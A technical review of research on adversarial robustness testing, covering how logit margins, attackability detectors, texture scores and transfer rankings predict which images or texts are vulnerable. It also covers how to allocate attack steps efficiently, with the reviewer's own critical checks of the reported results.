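The table shows how well the logit margin ranked inputs and separated vulnerable from robust ones. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen vulnerable input has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one, so guessing scores 50. The last column gives the share of robust inputs that a threshold catching 95% of the vulnerable ones would also flag.

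| Networks | Limit | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False positives at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 of 19 networks | L∞, 8/255 | 0.68–0.82 | 93.0–97.9 | 13–33% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA | L∞, 8/255 | 0.28 | 67.5 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, DyART | L∞, 8/255 | 0.43 | 83.3 | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | L∞, 8/255 | 0.74–0.85 | 94.4–98.0 | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 networks | L2, 0.5 | 0.66–0.80 | 95.6–99.0 | 6–22% |
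| ImageNet, 5 networks | L∞, 4/255 | 0.63–0.78 | 91.0–96.3 | 25–36% |

These results are very good for a quantity that takes a single run of the network to compute. AUROC is higher than the share of correctly ordered pairs because it only counts pairs on opposite sides of ε, and the input margins in those pairs tend to be further apart. For a network with a τ of 0.74, the logit margin orders 87% of all pairs correctly, but the AUROC is typically 94 to 97.

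Higher robust accuracy did not make a network more margin-consistent. On CIFAR-10, the network with the lowest robust accuracy, 36.9%, had a τ of 0.75, while the DyART network, with 63.9%, had a τ of only 0.43. So a good score on a robustness leaderboard doesn't tell a tester whether the logit margin will show which inputs are vulnerable.

A tester also cannot reuse one network's threshold on another. The logit margin threshold that detected 95% of vulnerable CIFAR-10 images ranged from 1.20 to 11.04 across networks. Setting the threshold and checking τ both require running some attacks, but a few hundred inputs are enough to check τ because the estimated correlation changed little with sample size.

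The logit margin can also show which classes are most vulnerable. In one strongly margin-consistent network, Ngnawé and colleagues found that classes with small input margins also had small logit margins, and that the two margins were correlated within each class. In a weakly margin-consistent network, the correlation differed greatly from class to class, so comparing classes by logit margin would have been misleading.

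The team measured distance, not attack steps, so the results support the logit margin as a predictor of effort only indirectly.

### The two networks that failed

One of the two failures is a network that the paper's text credits to Ding and colleagues but one of its tables credits to Wu and colleagues. The text is right, since Croce and Hein list the Ding network with the same two accuracies, 84.36% on ordinary images and 41.44% under AutoAttack.

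*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single ε of ordinary adversarial training with a separate one for each training image, set to that image's current margin, to enlarge margins directly. The other failing network comes from DyART, a 2023 method that also enlarges margins. Margin maximization alone may not explain the failures, because *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) puts TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, in the same family, and two TRADES networks had a τ of 0.74 and 0.75. An MMA network trained for L2 changes reached 0.66, the lowest of the ten L2 networks but far above 0.28.

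Errors in the measured input margins may explain part of the MMA failure. Ngnawé and colleagues used the untargeted version of FAB, which accepts any wrong class. When Croce and Hein ran that version on the MMA network, 47.18% of images were still classified correctly at 8/255, compared with 42.47% for the version that tries specific wrong classes and 41.44% for AutoAttack. Untargeted FAB therefore missed an adversarial example inside the ball for nearly 6% of the test images, and the distances it gave for those images were too large. On Mądry and colleagues' network, the gap was only 1.4 points.

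Errors on 6% of images are unlikely to explain a fall from about 0.75 to 0.28. Another score computed from the same network predicted the same FAB distances much better, which is direct evidence that the logit margin itself is the problem.

The pseudo-margin is the output of a small five-layer network that Ngnawé and colleagues trained to predict input margins from the large network's features. They estimated the input margins of 5,000 randomly chosen training images, then used 4,000 to train the small network and 1,000 to validate it.

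| Network | Score | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False positives at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5 | 83% |
| MMA | pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88.5 | 51% |
| DyART | logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3 | 83% |
| DyART | pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 93.7 | 33% |

In both networks, the last layer evidently discards some of the information that the features contain about the distance to the boundary. With the pseudo-margin, the DyART network is about as easy to screen as the worst of the other CIFAR-10 networks. The MMA network remains a poor candidate for screening, because catching 95% of its vulnerable images still requires attacking half of the robust ones.

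Computing the pseudo-margin first requires 5,000 attacks that search for the smallest possible change. For a test set of 10,000 images, that is half as many attacks as attacking every image. The pseudo-margin makes more sense for a network in use, which may have to screen millions of inputs.

### Robust accuracy from 500 attacked inputs

A tester who wants only the network's robust accuracy can attack a few images and use logit margins for the rest. Ngnawé and colleagues propose this procedure:

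1. Draw 500 test images at random, estimate their input margins with FAB, and mark those at or below ε as vulnerable.
2. Try logit-margin thresholds that catch at least 80% of the vulnerable images, and keep the one that gives the most accurate robust accuracy for the 500.
3. Run the network once on every test image, and count those that it classifies correctly with a logit margin above the threshold.

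On the strongly consistent networks, the estimates were close to the published robust accuracies for the full test sets. With 300 attacked images, the average error was already below two percentage points in most cases. The estimates were inaccurate on the two weakly consistent networks.

An error just under two points would be only slightly better than plain sampling achieves. When the true robust accuracy is 50%, attacking 300 random images and reporting the share that survive gives an average error of about 2.3 points, and 500 images give about 1.8. The logit margins may have improved the estimates, but the paper does not compare them with plain sampling.

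### The bias from skipping inputs

To find the vulnerable images themselves, a tester can limit the attacks to images with logit margins below the threshold. Skipping the other images introduces a bias.

Suppose a network correctly classifies 10,000 images, 5,000 vulnerable and 5,000 robust. The tester's threshold has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 13.42%, the rate for one of the best CIFAR-10 networks in the study.

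| | Vulnerable | Robust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 4,750 | 671 | 5,421 |
| Skipped | 250 | 4,329 | 4,579 |

Skipping images avoids 46% of the attacks. But if the tester counts every skipped image as robust, the reported robust accuracy is 52.5% instead of 50%. Counting them this way can only overstate robust accuracy, because some skipped images may have adversarial examples that the attack would have found. Testing a larger set of images doesn't reduce this error.

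The missed images are also unusual because they have the largest logit margins of all the vulnerable images, which makes the network look secure on them. Someone who studied only the adversarial examples found below the threshold, or retrained the network on them, would never see this kind of failure.

The 95% recall is an uncertain estimate. If the tester set the threshold using 500 attacked images, about 250 of them vulnerable, only a dozen or so vulnerable images fell above it. The true recall could easily be 92% or 98%, which would mean 400 or 100 missed images.

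Attacking a random sample of the skipped images corrects the bias. Of 500 images drawn from the 4,579, about 27 should turn out to be vulnerable. Scaling up gives

27 × 4,579 / 500 ≈ 247 missed images,

with a standard error of about 44. The corrected robust accuracy is then typically within half a percentage point of the truth, and is as likely to be too low as too high. The correction doesn't depend on the threshold's recall. With a badly chosen threshold the sample would simply contain more vulnerable images. It does require an attack that finds the adversarial examples that exist.

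The total is now 5,921 attacks. This is wasteful if the goal is only to estimate robust accuracy, because the same number of attacks on randomly chosen images would give an equally small standard error, about 0.4 points. But the tester gets a longer list of vulnerable images, about 4,777 instead of the 2,960 that random choice would yield.

A tester who wants only the robust accuracy should sample from both groups. With 320 attacks on images below the threshold and 180 on images above it, and the results weighted by group size, the standard error is about 1.2 points. Plain random sampling has a standard error of 2.2 points with 500 attacks, and would need about 1,400 to do as well. Using the logit margin this way introduces no bias even if the network is only weakly consistent, though the gain in precision would then be smaller.

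### When nearly every input is vulnerable

The benefit of skipping depends on how many inputs are robust. If 9,900 of the 10,000 images were vulnerable, and the recall and false-positive rate were the same as in the example, the tester would skip 495 vulnerable images and 87 robust ones. This would avoid only 582 attacks, 85% of which would have succeeded.

AUROC measures how well a score separates vulnerable inputs from robust ones, so it is undefined when every input is vulnerable. Ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 are in this position at ε = 8/255, where their robust accuracy is zero. The best rule is then to attack every input, which a tester can do without checking the logits.

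With a smaller ε, some inputs would be robust again, since the distances still differ. Ngnawé and colleagues varied ε for their adversarially trained networks and found that detection stayed good over a range of values, but below 2/255 and above 16/255 one group became too small for a useful test. They did not measure τ on networks without adversarial training. On such networks, the logit margin might still predict how many steps or queries an attack needs, as it did in some of Suya and colleagues' experiments, even when it doesn't predict whether the attack will succeed.

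### Later tests

Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) later applied margin consistency to medical images in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, but they did not test the main claim. They trained networks to distinguish five growth patterns of lung cancer on 143 microscope slides, giving slides with small logit margins more weight in training. They report a τ of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, which they describe as agreement between features and logits. Since the last layer is linear, distances in feature space are logit gaps divided by the norms of weight differences, so the two should largely agree however robust the network is. Margin consistency concerns distances between images, and measuring those requires an attack or a verifier.

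In a more critical study from October 2026, *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues argue that a score computed at a single point, such as the logit margin, can miss instability nearby. They prove that an input can have an arbitrarily large logit margin even when the network's output changes arbitrarily steeply around it. Their example is a classifier with two logits. One is always zero, and the other equals A at the chosen input and falls by n for every unit of distance in one direction. The logit margin is therefore A, and the boundary is at distance A/n. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the logit margin is 10 but the input margin is 0.01.

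The proof is correct, but it doesn't contradict margin consistency. The example is a linear classifier with the same slope everywhere, so every input's logit margin is n times its distance to the boundary, and the classifier is perfectly margin-consistent. The logit margin can rank inputs wrongly only when the slope differs between inputs.

Asante and colleagues propose a score that measures the slope. They flip, crop or partly erase an image in a way that preserves its class, then divide the change in the logits by the change in the pixels. They prove that the score never exceeds the local Lipschitz constant if the altered image stays within the ball around the original. A flipped photograph is almost always far outside a ball of radius 8/255, so the guarantee rarely applies at the usual limits.

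They then used the scores to speed up adversarial training by running PGD on only 20% of the images in each training batch. The table shows the percentage of test images that the trained models still classified correctly under a 50-step PGD attack.

| Dataset | PGD on all images | Random 20% | 20% by logit margin | 20% by local stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.9 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
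| CIFAR-10 | 36.1 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 38.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 10.2 | 12.8 | 18.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.8 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 12.9 |

Choosing by logit margin did better than choosing at random on CIFAR-100, no better on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Choosing by local stability did best among the selective methods on all four datasets, and beat full adversarial training on three.

This is good evidence against using the logit margin to choose training images, but weak evidence about whether the margin identifies vulnerable ones. The most vulnerable images need not be the most useful to train on, and a network's slopes may vary more early in training than in the finished networks that Ngnawé and colleagues measured. The methods probably also differed in more than how they scored images. On CIFAR-10, training with the logit margin took 100 minutes, compared with 16 for local stability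 and 19 for PGD on every image. Computing the logit margin takes one run of the network per image and the stability score takes two, so something else in the margin-based method must account for the extra time, and it may also have affected the accuracy.

The logit margin measures the gap and the stability score measures the slope, so dividing the margin by the score would give a rough version of the linear formula for the input margin. Asante and colleagues did not include that ratio in their comparison.

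## Attackability across models: is vulnerability a property of the input?

A logit margin describes one input on one network, so a tester has to measure it again for each new network. This would be unnecessary if the same inputs were fragile on every network. Attackability treats fragility as a property of the input, measured by how small a change is enough to fool a model. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) tried to predict attackability for a held-out network.

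### Images that are fragile on every network

Raina and Gales measure the smallest change to an image that alters a network's prediction. The image is attackable on that network if this change is below a strict limit, robust if it is above a much larger limit, and neither if it falls in between. An image is universally attackable if it is attackable on every network in a set. With a strict limit of 0.05, an image that needs changes of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07 on three networks is attackable on the first two, so it is not universally attackable.

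They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three known networks (a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet) and a wide ResNet as the unseen target. They built their detector in three steps:

1. Attack 10,000 held-back training images on each known network with the fast gradient sign method, and label each image by the size of the change it needed.
2. For each known network, train a small network with one hidden layer to predict this label from the known network's features.
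3. For a new image, average the three predicted probabilities.

They then raise the average to a power, because adding networks can only shrink the set of universally attackable images. The power doesn't change the ranking of the images, so it doesn't affect the results below, which use the best threshold for each score.

The table compares the detector with two simpler rules that treat low confidence as a sign of fragility. The F1 score combines the share of flagged images that belong in the category with the share of images in the category that the detector flags. A perfect score is 1.

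| Images to find | Dataset | Target's own confidence | Known networks' confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on the target | CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| Attackable on the target | CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| Attackable on all four | CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| Attackable on all four | CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Robust on the target | CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.435 |
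| Robust on the target | CIFAR-100 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.385 |
| Robust on all four | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| Robust on all four | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |

The high scores in the upper half are less impressive given that flagging every image already does well. If a share p of the images is attackable, it gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 when p is one half. The result in the lower half is better, because the detector found rare images there far better than confidence did. These were the CIFAR-100 images that were robust on all four networks. They made up at most 1.3% of the images, since any score's threshold can be set to flag every image and a best F1 of 0.026 therefore limits how common they could be.

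The same calculation limits how much the networks could have disagreed. For images attackable on the wide ResNet but on none of the other three networks, the lowest of the best F1 scores was 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and 0.018 on CIFAR-100, so these images made up at most 0.3% and 0.9% of the test sets. If each network were attackable on a random half of the images, the share would be about 6%. This is evidence that the networks' attackable images overlap, but one very fragile network among the other three would be enough to make the shares this low. Raina and Gales don't report how closely the networks' rankings of the images agreed. On Bosman and colleagues' small MNIST networks, the rankings agreed only moderately.

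I'd also expect many of the "robust" images to have been false alarms of the attack.

The generous limit was 0.39, or about 99 of 255 colour levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step. When Raina and Gales switched to eight-step PGD, they lowered the two limits to 0.03 and 0.10, and the detector's F1 for CIFAR-100 images robust on all four networks fell to 0.233, though neither confidence rule scored above 0.006.

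The order of the images depended much less on the attack. On each known network, the changes found by the fast gradient sign method had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.95 with those found by five other attacks, including PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

### When distance is measured between sentences

Text has no pixels to nudge, so an attacker replaces words. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) measure the size of such a change with a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector of length 1. If h is the vector of the original sentence and h′ that of the altered one, then

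distance = 1 − h · h′.

A sentence's smallest change is the distance from the sentence to the closest altered version that fools the network. Each attack has its own rules about which replacements it may try. One may allow only close synonyms with the same part of speech, while another uses replacements generated by a language model. The smallest change is therefore taken over a different set of sentences for each attack, whereas image attacks with the same norm and limit all search the same ball.

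The detector worked well as long as the attack stayed the same. Raina and Gales trained it on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa using the TextFooler attack, and tested it on a fourth language model, Electra. Its F1 was 0.461 for attackable film reviews, compared with 0.244 for Electra's own confidence, and 0.516 for attackable tweets, compared with 0.457.

The advantage disappeared when attackability was measured with another attack, BAE. The detector and both confidence rules scored 0.555 on film reviews and 0.582 or 0.583 on tweets. Such similar scores would be expected if the best threshold for each method flagged every text. The sizes of the smallest changes found by the two attacks had a rank correlation of only 0.03 to 0.17, so a text's fragility under one attack was a poor guide to its fragility under the other.

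The attacks agreed somewhat more about which texts were hard to attack. On BERT, four attacks had success rates of 64% to 81%, and at least one of them succeeded on 96.1% of the texts. If their failures had been independent, only 0.3% of the texts would have resisted all four, but 3.9% did. The detector also kept some of its advantage in finding robust film reviews under the BAE attack, with an F1 of 0.250 compared with 0.129 for the better of the two confidence rules. For text, then, whether an input is attackable depends on the attack, which any such claim needs to specify.

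### Scoring an image by its texture

The detector still needs known networks and thousands of attacks for training. *OTI* (Liang, Liu and Pun, 2026) computes a score from the image alone. The score, object texture intensity, is based on the observation that attacks succeed more often on images in which the object is small and on images with weak texture and low contrast.

To compute it, they mark which pixels belong to the object. They then apply a Sobel filter, which compares neighbouring pixels and gives large values at edges and in fine detail. Finally they add up the absolute values inside the object and divide by the size of the whole image:

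OTI(x) = ‖ object(x) ⊙ (f ∗ x) ‖₁ / (C · H · W)

Here object(x) is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, f ∗ x is the filtered image, ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and C, H and W are the image's number of colour channels, height and width. A low score predicts an easy attack. An object that fills a tenth of the image and has an average texture of 0.5 scores 0.05, while one that fills half the image and has an average texture of 0.2 scores 0.10, so the smaller object counts as more attackable despite its stronger texture.

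The score that Liang and colleagues call model-free requires neither the classifier under attack nor a substitute for it, so a tester without access to either can still compute it. For photographs, however, it uses a trained network to outline the object.

They ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, built adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer, and tested them on eight other networks. With perturbations limited to 10/255, the attacks succeeded 13.39 percentage points more often on the most attackable 10% of images than on a random selection. The gain was 13.55 points when several networks together produced the examples, and 6.79 points when the attack targeted a particular wrong class with a limit of 16/255. Success rates necessarily fell as the selection widened, because selecting every image gives no gain. The 90% of images outside the most attackable tenth were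 only about 1.5 points below average, so a low score can identify some easily attacked images, but a high score is weak evidence that an image is hard to attack.

In a separate test on 1,000 images, two black-box attacks needed smaller changes for images with low scores. This supports the score more directly, because attackability is defined by the size of the change.

Object area alone usually predicted success better than texture alone, and the combined score was the best predictor throughout. Liang and colleagues argue that adversarial changes consist largely of fine detail, which strong texture in the object can withstand. The comparison is a weak test of this explanation because their texture-only score included the background.

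### How much of the gain comes from ordinary mistakes

Liang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the network's prediction is wrong afterward. Images that the network misclassified before the attack therefore count as successes, and networks are most likely to misclassify small, faint objects.

The results on adversarially trained targets make this a serious concern. Liang and colleagues attacked six such networks with examples built on an ordinary ResNet-50, and the most attackable 10% gave a gain of 12.24 points, nearly as large as on undefended networks. Yet examples from an ordinary network rarely fool an adversarially trained one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tried seven attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which succeeded on only 0.4% to 2.2% of images. Ordinary mistakes would have raised those rates,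 so the target must have classified nearly all of the images correctly before the attacks. The two studies used different networks and attacks, but a gain of 12 points is hard to explain by transfer alone. Much of it probably comes from images that the targets already misclassified, and a rerun on correctly classified images would show whether it does.

### Scores that use other networks

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, removed misclassified images and scored finished adversarial examples. They built each example on one network and submitted it to three others. The score is one minus the average probability that those three gave the true class. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, the score is 0.7. This score ranks examples better than a count of the networks fooled, because many examples fool the same number of networks and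 would tie.

Across 25 pairs of source and target networks on ImageNet, PGD examples with perturbations of at most 4/255 fooled the target 33% of the time on average without ranking, and 95% of the time among the top 10% by score. With a ResNet-18 as source and a vision transformer as target, the success rate was 21% without ranking, 97% for the top 5%, 93% for the top 10% and 79% for the top 20%.

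These gains are several times those of OTI, but the score also uses much more information, since it amounts to trying the attack on three similar networks, whereas OTI uses only the unaltered image. Two rules that needed less computation did badly, one based on a single network's confidence in the unaltered image and the other on its sensitivity to noise. Only 45 of 100 combinations of networks gave a useful ranking, and even then only for the very top of the list.

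The zero-gradient score of Karunanayake and colleagues falls between the other two in its requirements, since it needs a gradient from one substitute network but no finished attack. They support the score with a theoretical argument for a linear model. Liang and colleagues compared OTI with random selection but not with either of the model-based scores, so it is unclear how much accuracy a tester loses by not using a network.

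### The case for the image

Some images may be hard to classify because their object is small, blurred, or similar to something from another class. Any reasonable classifier would then have a decision boundary near these images.

The clearest support for treating vulnerability as a property of the input comes from *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021). Katzir and Elovici trained a source network and 100 target networks on MNIST that differed only in their starting weights. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images and recorded the share of targets that each example fooled. This share had a standard deviation of 0.18 over all the examples but only 0.02 on average among examples made from the same image, so it depended far more on the original image than on the change made to it.

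Levy and colleagues similarly found that, on larger networks, choosing which image to attack improved transfer a great deal, while choosing the best of more than 20 changes to a fixed image improved it only modestly.

Katzir and Elovici nevertheless conclude that an attacker can't predict whether an example will fool a particular target. The two findings are compatible, because an attacker can know that an example fools half of all targets without knowing whether it will fool the next one. Katzir and Elovici's examples also lay very close to the source network's boundary, where small differences between networks determine the outcome. An attacker who can choose the image is more likely to succeed, since Levy and colleagues' top 5% on ImageNet succeeded at least 93% of the time for every pair of networks.

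### The case for learned features

However, all these networks learned from the same training images, so they may share weaknesses because they learned the same patterns. Some patterns predict the class well but are so faint that a small change to the image can erase or imitate them. Networks that rely on the same faint pattern are all fragile on images where that pattern decides the prediction.

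Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, separate adversarial examples that exploit these fragile features from what they call bugs, blind spots of one particular network. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and compare the copies' average output on the original image and on the adversarial example. They then divide the difference by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the copies also respond to the adversarial example as they would to an image of another class, while a result near 0 means that the change affects only the attacked network.

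This measure treats whatever transfers between copies as a feature, an assumption that needs independent support. Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on adversarial examples labelled with the wrong class the attack had targeted. These networks still classified 62.0% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the attack's changes must have contained real information about the classes. Networks trained on examples built not to transfer reached only 11.3% accuracy, barely above chance. About 86% of these non-transferring examples also returned to their original class after a random flip, crop, rotation or shift in colour.

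The next table gives the percentage of successful adversarial examples that scored below 0.10 and so were probably bugs. Sharpness-aware training keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly.

| Perturbation limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
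| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 |

At small perturbation limits, many adversarial examples are specific to one network. A list of fragile seeds should therefore transfer best between ordinary networks at larger limits, and less well between adversarially trained networks at the usual 8/255. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Crawford and colleagues classified only the example that PGD found, and a seed with a bug nearby may also have a feature-based example slightly further away.

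Training also changes the distances for the same images. The average L∞ change needed to alter the features was 0.013 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.051 on the adversarially trained one. The standard deviation also grew about fourfold, from 0.006 to 0.024. Attackability could still be a property of the image in relative terms if every image's distance grew by the same factor, because their order would be unchanged, but the averages don't show whether this happened.

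Studies of transfer also suggest that training matters. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 at most 6.4% of the time, despite their shared architecture. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples transferred better from adversarially trained networks than from ordinary ones, both within and between convolutional networks and transformers. This evidence is indirect, because an input can be equally far from two networks' decision boundaries but in different directions, as Suya and colleagues' results suggested.

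OTI fits both accounts. Weak texture may make an image hard for any classifier, or it may matter only because networks trained on ImageNet have learned to rely on texture. Neither account explains why Bosman and colleagues' MNIST networks, all trained on the same digits, did not agree more closely, so some of the difficulty evidently depends on the individual network.

### An experiment to separate the two

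To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need to change what networks learn while keeping the test images fixed. They could train one group of networks on photographs with randomly replaced surface textures, so that only shape predicts the class, and another on photographs with scrambled shapes, so that only texture does. Each group should include several architectures and starting weights. They would then measure input margins on the unaltered test images that every network classifies correctly, rank the images by margin for each network, and compare how similar the rankings are.

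If difficulty comes from the image, two networks from different groups should agree about as well as two from the same group. If it comes from learned features, networks should agree closely within each group and much less between groups. Agreement within a group also shows how much difficulty depends on the individual network. Restricting the test to correctly classified images would remove many of the hardest ones, so the test would probably understate the role of the image.

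*Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) comes close to the complementary experiment, which changes the image and keeps the networks the same. It builds on OTI and sharpens an image's fine detail to reduce the weaknesses that several networks share. If the networks all had similar training, a benefit from sharpening doesn't show whether weak texture makes the image itself hard to classify or matters only to networks that have learned to use texture. Testing on networks trained to ignore texture could distinguish these cases. Sharpening should protect the image on those networks too in the first case, and should do little in the second.

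## Dividing a fixed number of attack steps among inputs

A tester with a limited number of attack steps must decide how many to use on each input. Suya and colleagues' attackers could skip the hard seeds because any adversarial example counted towards their quota, but someone measuring robust accuracy needs a result for every input. Testers usually give every input the same number of PGD steps, often 20 to 100, which takes about 40 to 200 times as much computation as a single prediction, according to *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025). Xu and colleagues instead estimate how hard each photograph will be to attack and give the harder ones more steps.

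### From a detector's confidence to a distance

A pedestrian detector has no runner-up class that could overtake the winner. It proposes many boxes, gives each a confidence between 0 and 1, and keeps those above a threshold τ. Xu and colleagues match each person to one box, with confidence s, and define the margin as

g = log s − log τ

Like a classifier's logit gap, g is positive while the prediction is unchanged and zero when it is about to change. The analogy is imperfect because the detector also removes boxes that overlap a more confident one. Suppressing the matched box can allow a neighbouring box to remain, so the detector may still detect the person after g reaches zero.

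Their Quad-CLEVER formula comes from approximating g by a quadratic along its steepest downhill direction. With starting slope b and curvature κ, the margin at distance r is

g(r) ≈ g − b·r + ½·κ·r²

The estimated distance is the smallest positive r at which this equals zero. The quadratic formula gives (b − √(b² − 2κg))/κ, which is undefined when κ is zero. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by b + √(b² − 2κg) gives the Quad-CLEVER estimate, 2g/(b + √(b² − 2κg)), which also works when κ is zero. With a margin of 1 and a slope of 2, the distance is 0.5 for zero curvature, 0.67 for a curvature of 1.5 and 0.41 for a curvature of −2.

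This example has no real solution when the curvature is above 2. Xu and colleagues do not say what score such a person gets, and the choice can change the ranking. At a curvature of exactly 2, the estimate is 1. If the program used the straight-line estimate for any higher curvature, the score would drop to 0.5 just above 2, and a hard person would count as easy. Replacing the negative number under the root with zero would keep the score at 1. Treating the distance as infinite would rank the person as hardest.

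Curvature matters more here than for an ordinary logit gap. Their detector, YOLOv8s, computes its confidence by passing a raw score through the sigmoid function, which flattens out near 1. Suppose the confidence is 0.8, the threshold is 0.25, and the raw score falls by 1 per unit of distance. The box then reaches the threshold at a distance of 2.5. The straight-line estimate is 5.8, because the log of the confidence initially falls by only 0.2 per unit of distance, while the quadratic estimate is 2.8. At a confidence of 0.99, the true distance is 5.7, the straight-line estimate is 138 and the quadratic estimate is 16. The quadratic correction removes most of the error, but the remaining error grows with confidence. Measuring the margin in raw scores would avoid this problem.

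Because the attack succeeds once any one person disappears, Xu and colleagues give each image the smallest score of any person in it.

### How well the score predicts the number of steps

The rank correlation with PGD's step counts was 0.975 on BDD100K, a set of driving photographs, and 0.922 on EventPed, a harder set with night scenes and partly hidden pedestrians. For TOG, it was 0.607 on BDD100K and 0.701 on EventPed. A second set of results in the same paper has slightly higher correlations for EventPed, 0.929 with PGD and 0.735 with TOG.

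The number of people in a photograph explains part of TOG's lower correlation. On BDD100K, the correlation fell from 0.74 for photographs with one person to 0.50 for those with three, while PGD's stayed near 0.98. The score describes only the most vulnerable person, but TOG's progress may depend on everyone in the photograph. But on EventPed, TOG's correlation rose slightly with the number of people.

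Mostly the same photographs were hard for both attacks. Of the fifth that took PGD the most steps, 71% on BDD100K and 80% on EventPed were also in TOG's hardest fifth, compared with 20% by chance. On EventPed, only 65% of the fifth that Quad-CLEVER ranked hardest were in TOG's hardest fifth, so a PGD run identified TOG's hard photographs better than Quad-CLEVER's advance estimate did. Both attacks were run on the same detector, so these results do not show that the photographs would be hard to attack on other networks.

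Xu and colleagues do not report how well the straight-line estimate g/b, or the confidence alone, would have ranked the same photographs, so it is unclear how much the curvature term contributes to the correlations.

### The routing rule and its controls

In the simplest version of the method, two thresholds on the score divide images into easy, medium and hard, and each group gets its own step limit. The main version uses a sliding scale:

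limit = K_min + (K_max − K_min) · ρ^γ, rounded to the nearest 10

Here ρ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is where the logarithm of an image's score falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and γ is normally 1. Suppose the 5th percentile is a score of 0.01, the 95th is 1, and the limits run from 10 to 210 steps. An image with a score of 0.1 is halfway along the logarithmic scale, so it gets 110 steps. Raising γ moves most limits towards the minimum, and at high values of γ the advantage over equal limits disappeared.

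Xu and colleagues compared this routing with three controls. The first shuffled the same step limits randomly among the images. The second gave every image a limit close to the routing's average. The third ran the attack at a series of fixed limits to draw a curve of success against steps. The table gives the gain in success rate over each control, in percentage points, and the number of steps saved per image at an equal success rate.

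| Dataset | Attack | Over shuffled limits | Over uniform limit | Over fixed-limit curve | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | PGD | 5.78 | 3.45 | 3.08 | 11.42 |
| BDD100K | TOG | 5.00 | 2.52 | 1.50 | 2.36 |
| EventPed | PGD | 1.69 | −0.41 | 0.58 | 2.25 |
| EventPed | TOG | 0.07 | 2.67 | 0.92 | 2.13 |

The gain over a uniform limit, 3.45 points, is closer to what a tester would see than the headline gain of 5.78 points, which is over shuffled limits that no tester would choose. Shuffling is a good check that the ranking contains information. But shuffled limits usually do worse than a uniform limit, because each extra step tends to bring fewer new successes, so moving 50 steps from one random image to another loses more successes than it gains.

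The evidence for any gain on EventPed is weak. Shuffled limits did better than the uniform limit by 2.6 points with TOG and worse by 2.1 points with PGD, although neither control uses any information about difficulty. Xu and colleagues give no error ranges, and gains of one or two points may well be noise.

The savings also exclude the computation needed for the score. For each person, the gradient takes about as much computation as an attack step, and the second-derivative calculation takes at least as much again. Scoring a photograph with two people therefore takes the equivalent of four steps or more, which cancels a saving of about two steps per image but not the saving of 11.42 steps.

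Some of the benefit may also come from the very short steps. The perturbation limit was 2.0 and each step had length 0.005, so an attack needs at least 400 steps to reach the limit. An image given 100 steps can move at most 0.5, a quarter of the permitted distance. Giving a hard image more steps therefore also allows a larger change, and a tester could get some of the same effect by taking longer steps on every image.

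### What early stopping already saves

Early stopping means ending an attack as soon as it succeeds. It requires no forecast, and Xu and colleagues used it in their runs. A set of 100 made-up inputs illustrates its effect. The attack succeeds on 60 of them after 10 steps and on 20 after 80 steps, and it never succeeds on the other 20.

| Policy | Steps run | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps each, no early stopping | 10,000 | 80 |
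| Limit of 100, early stopping | 4,200 | 80 |
| Limit of 80, early stopping | 3,800 | 80 |
| Limit of 40, early stopping | 2,200 | 60 |
| Limits of 10 for easy inputs and 85 for the rest, early stopping | 3,900 | 80 |
| Perfect routing | 2,200 | 80 |

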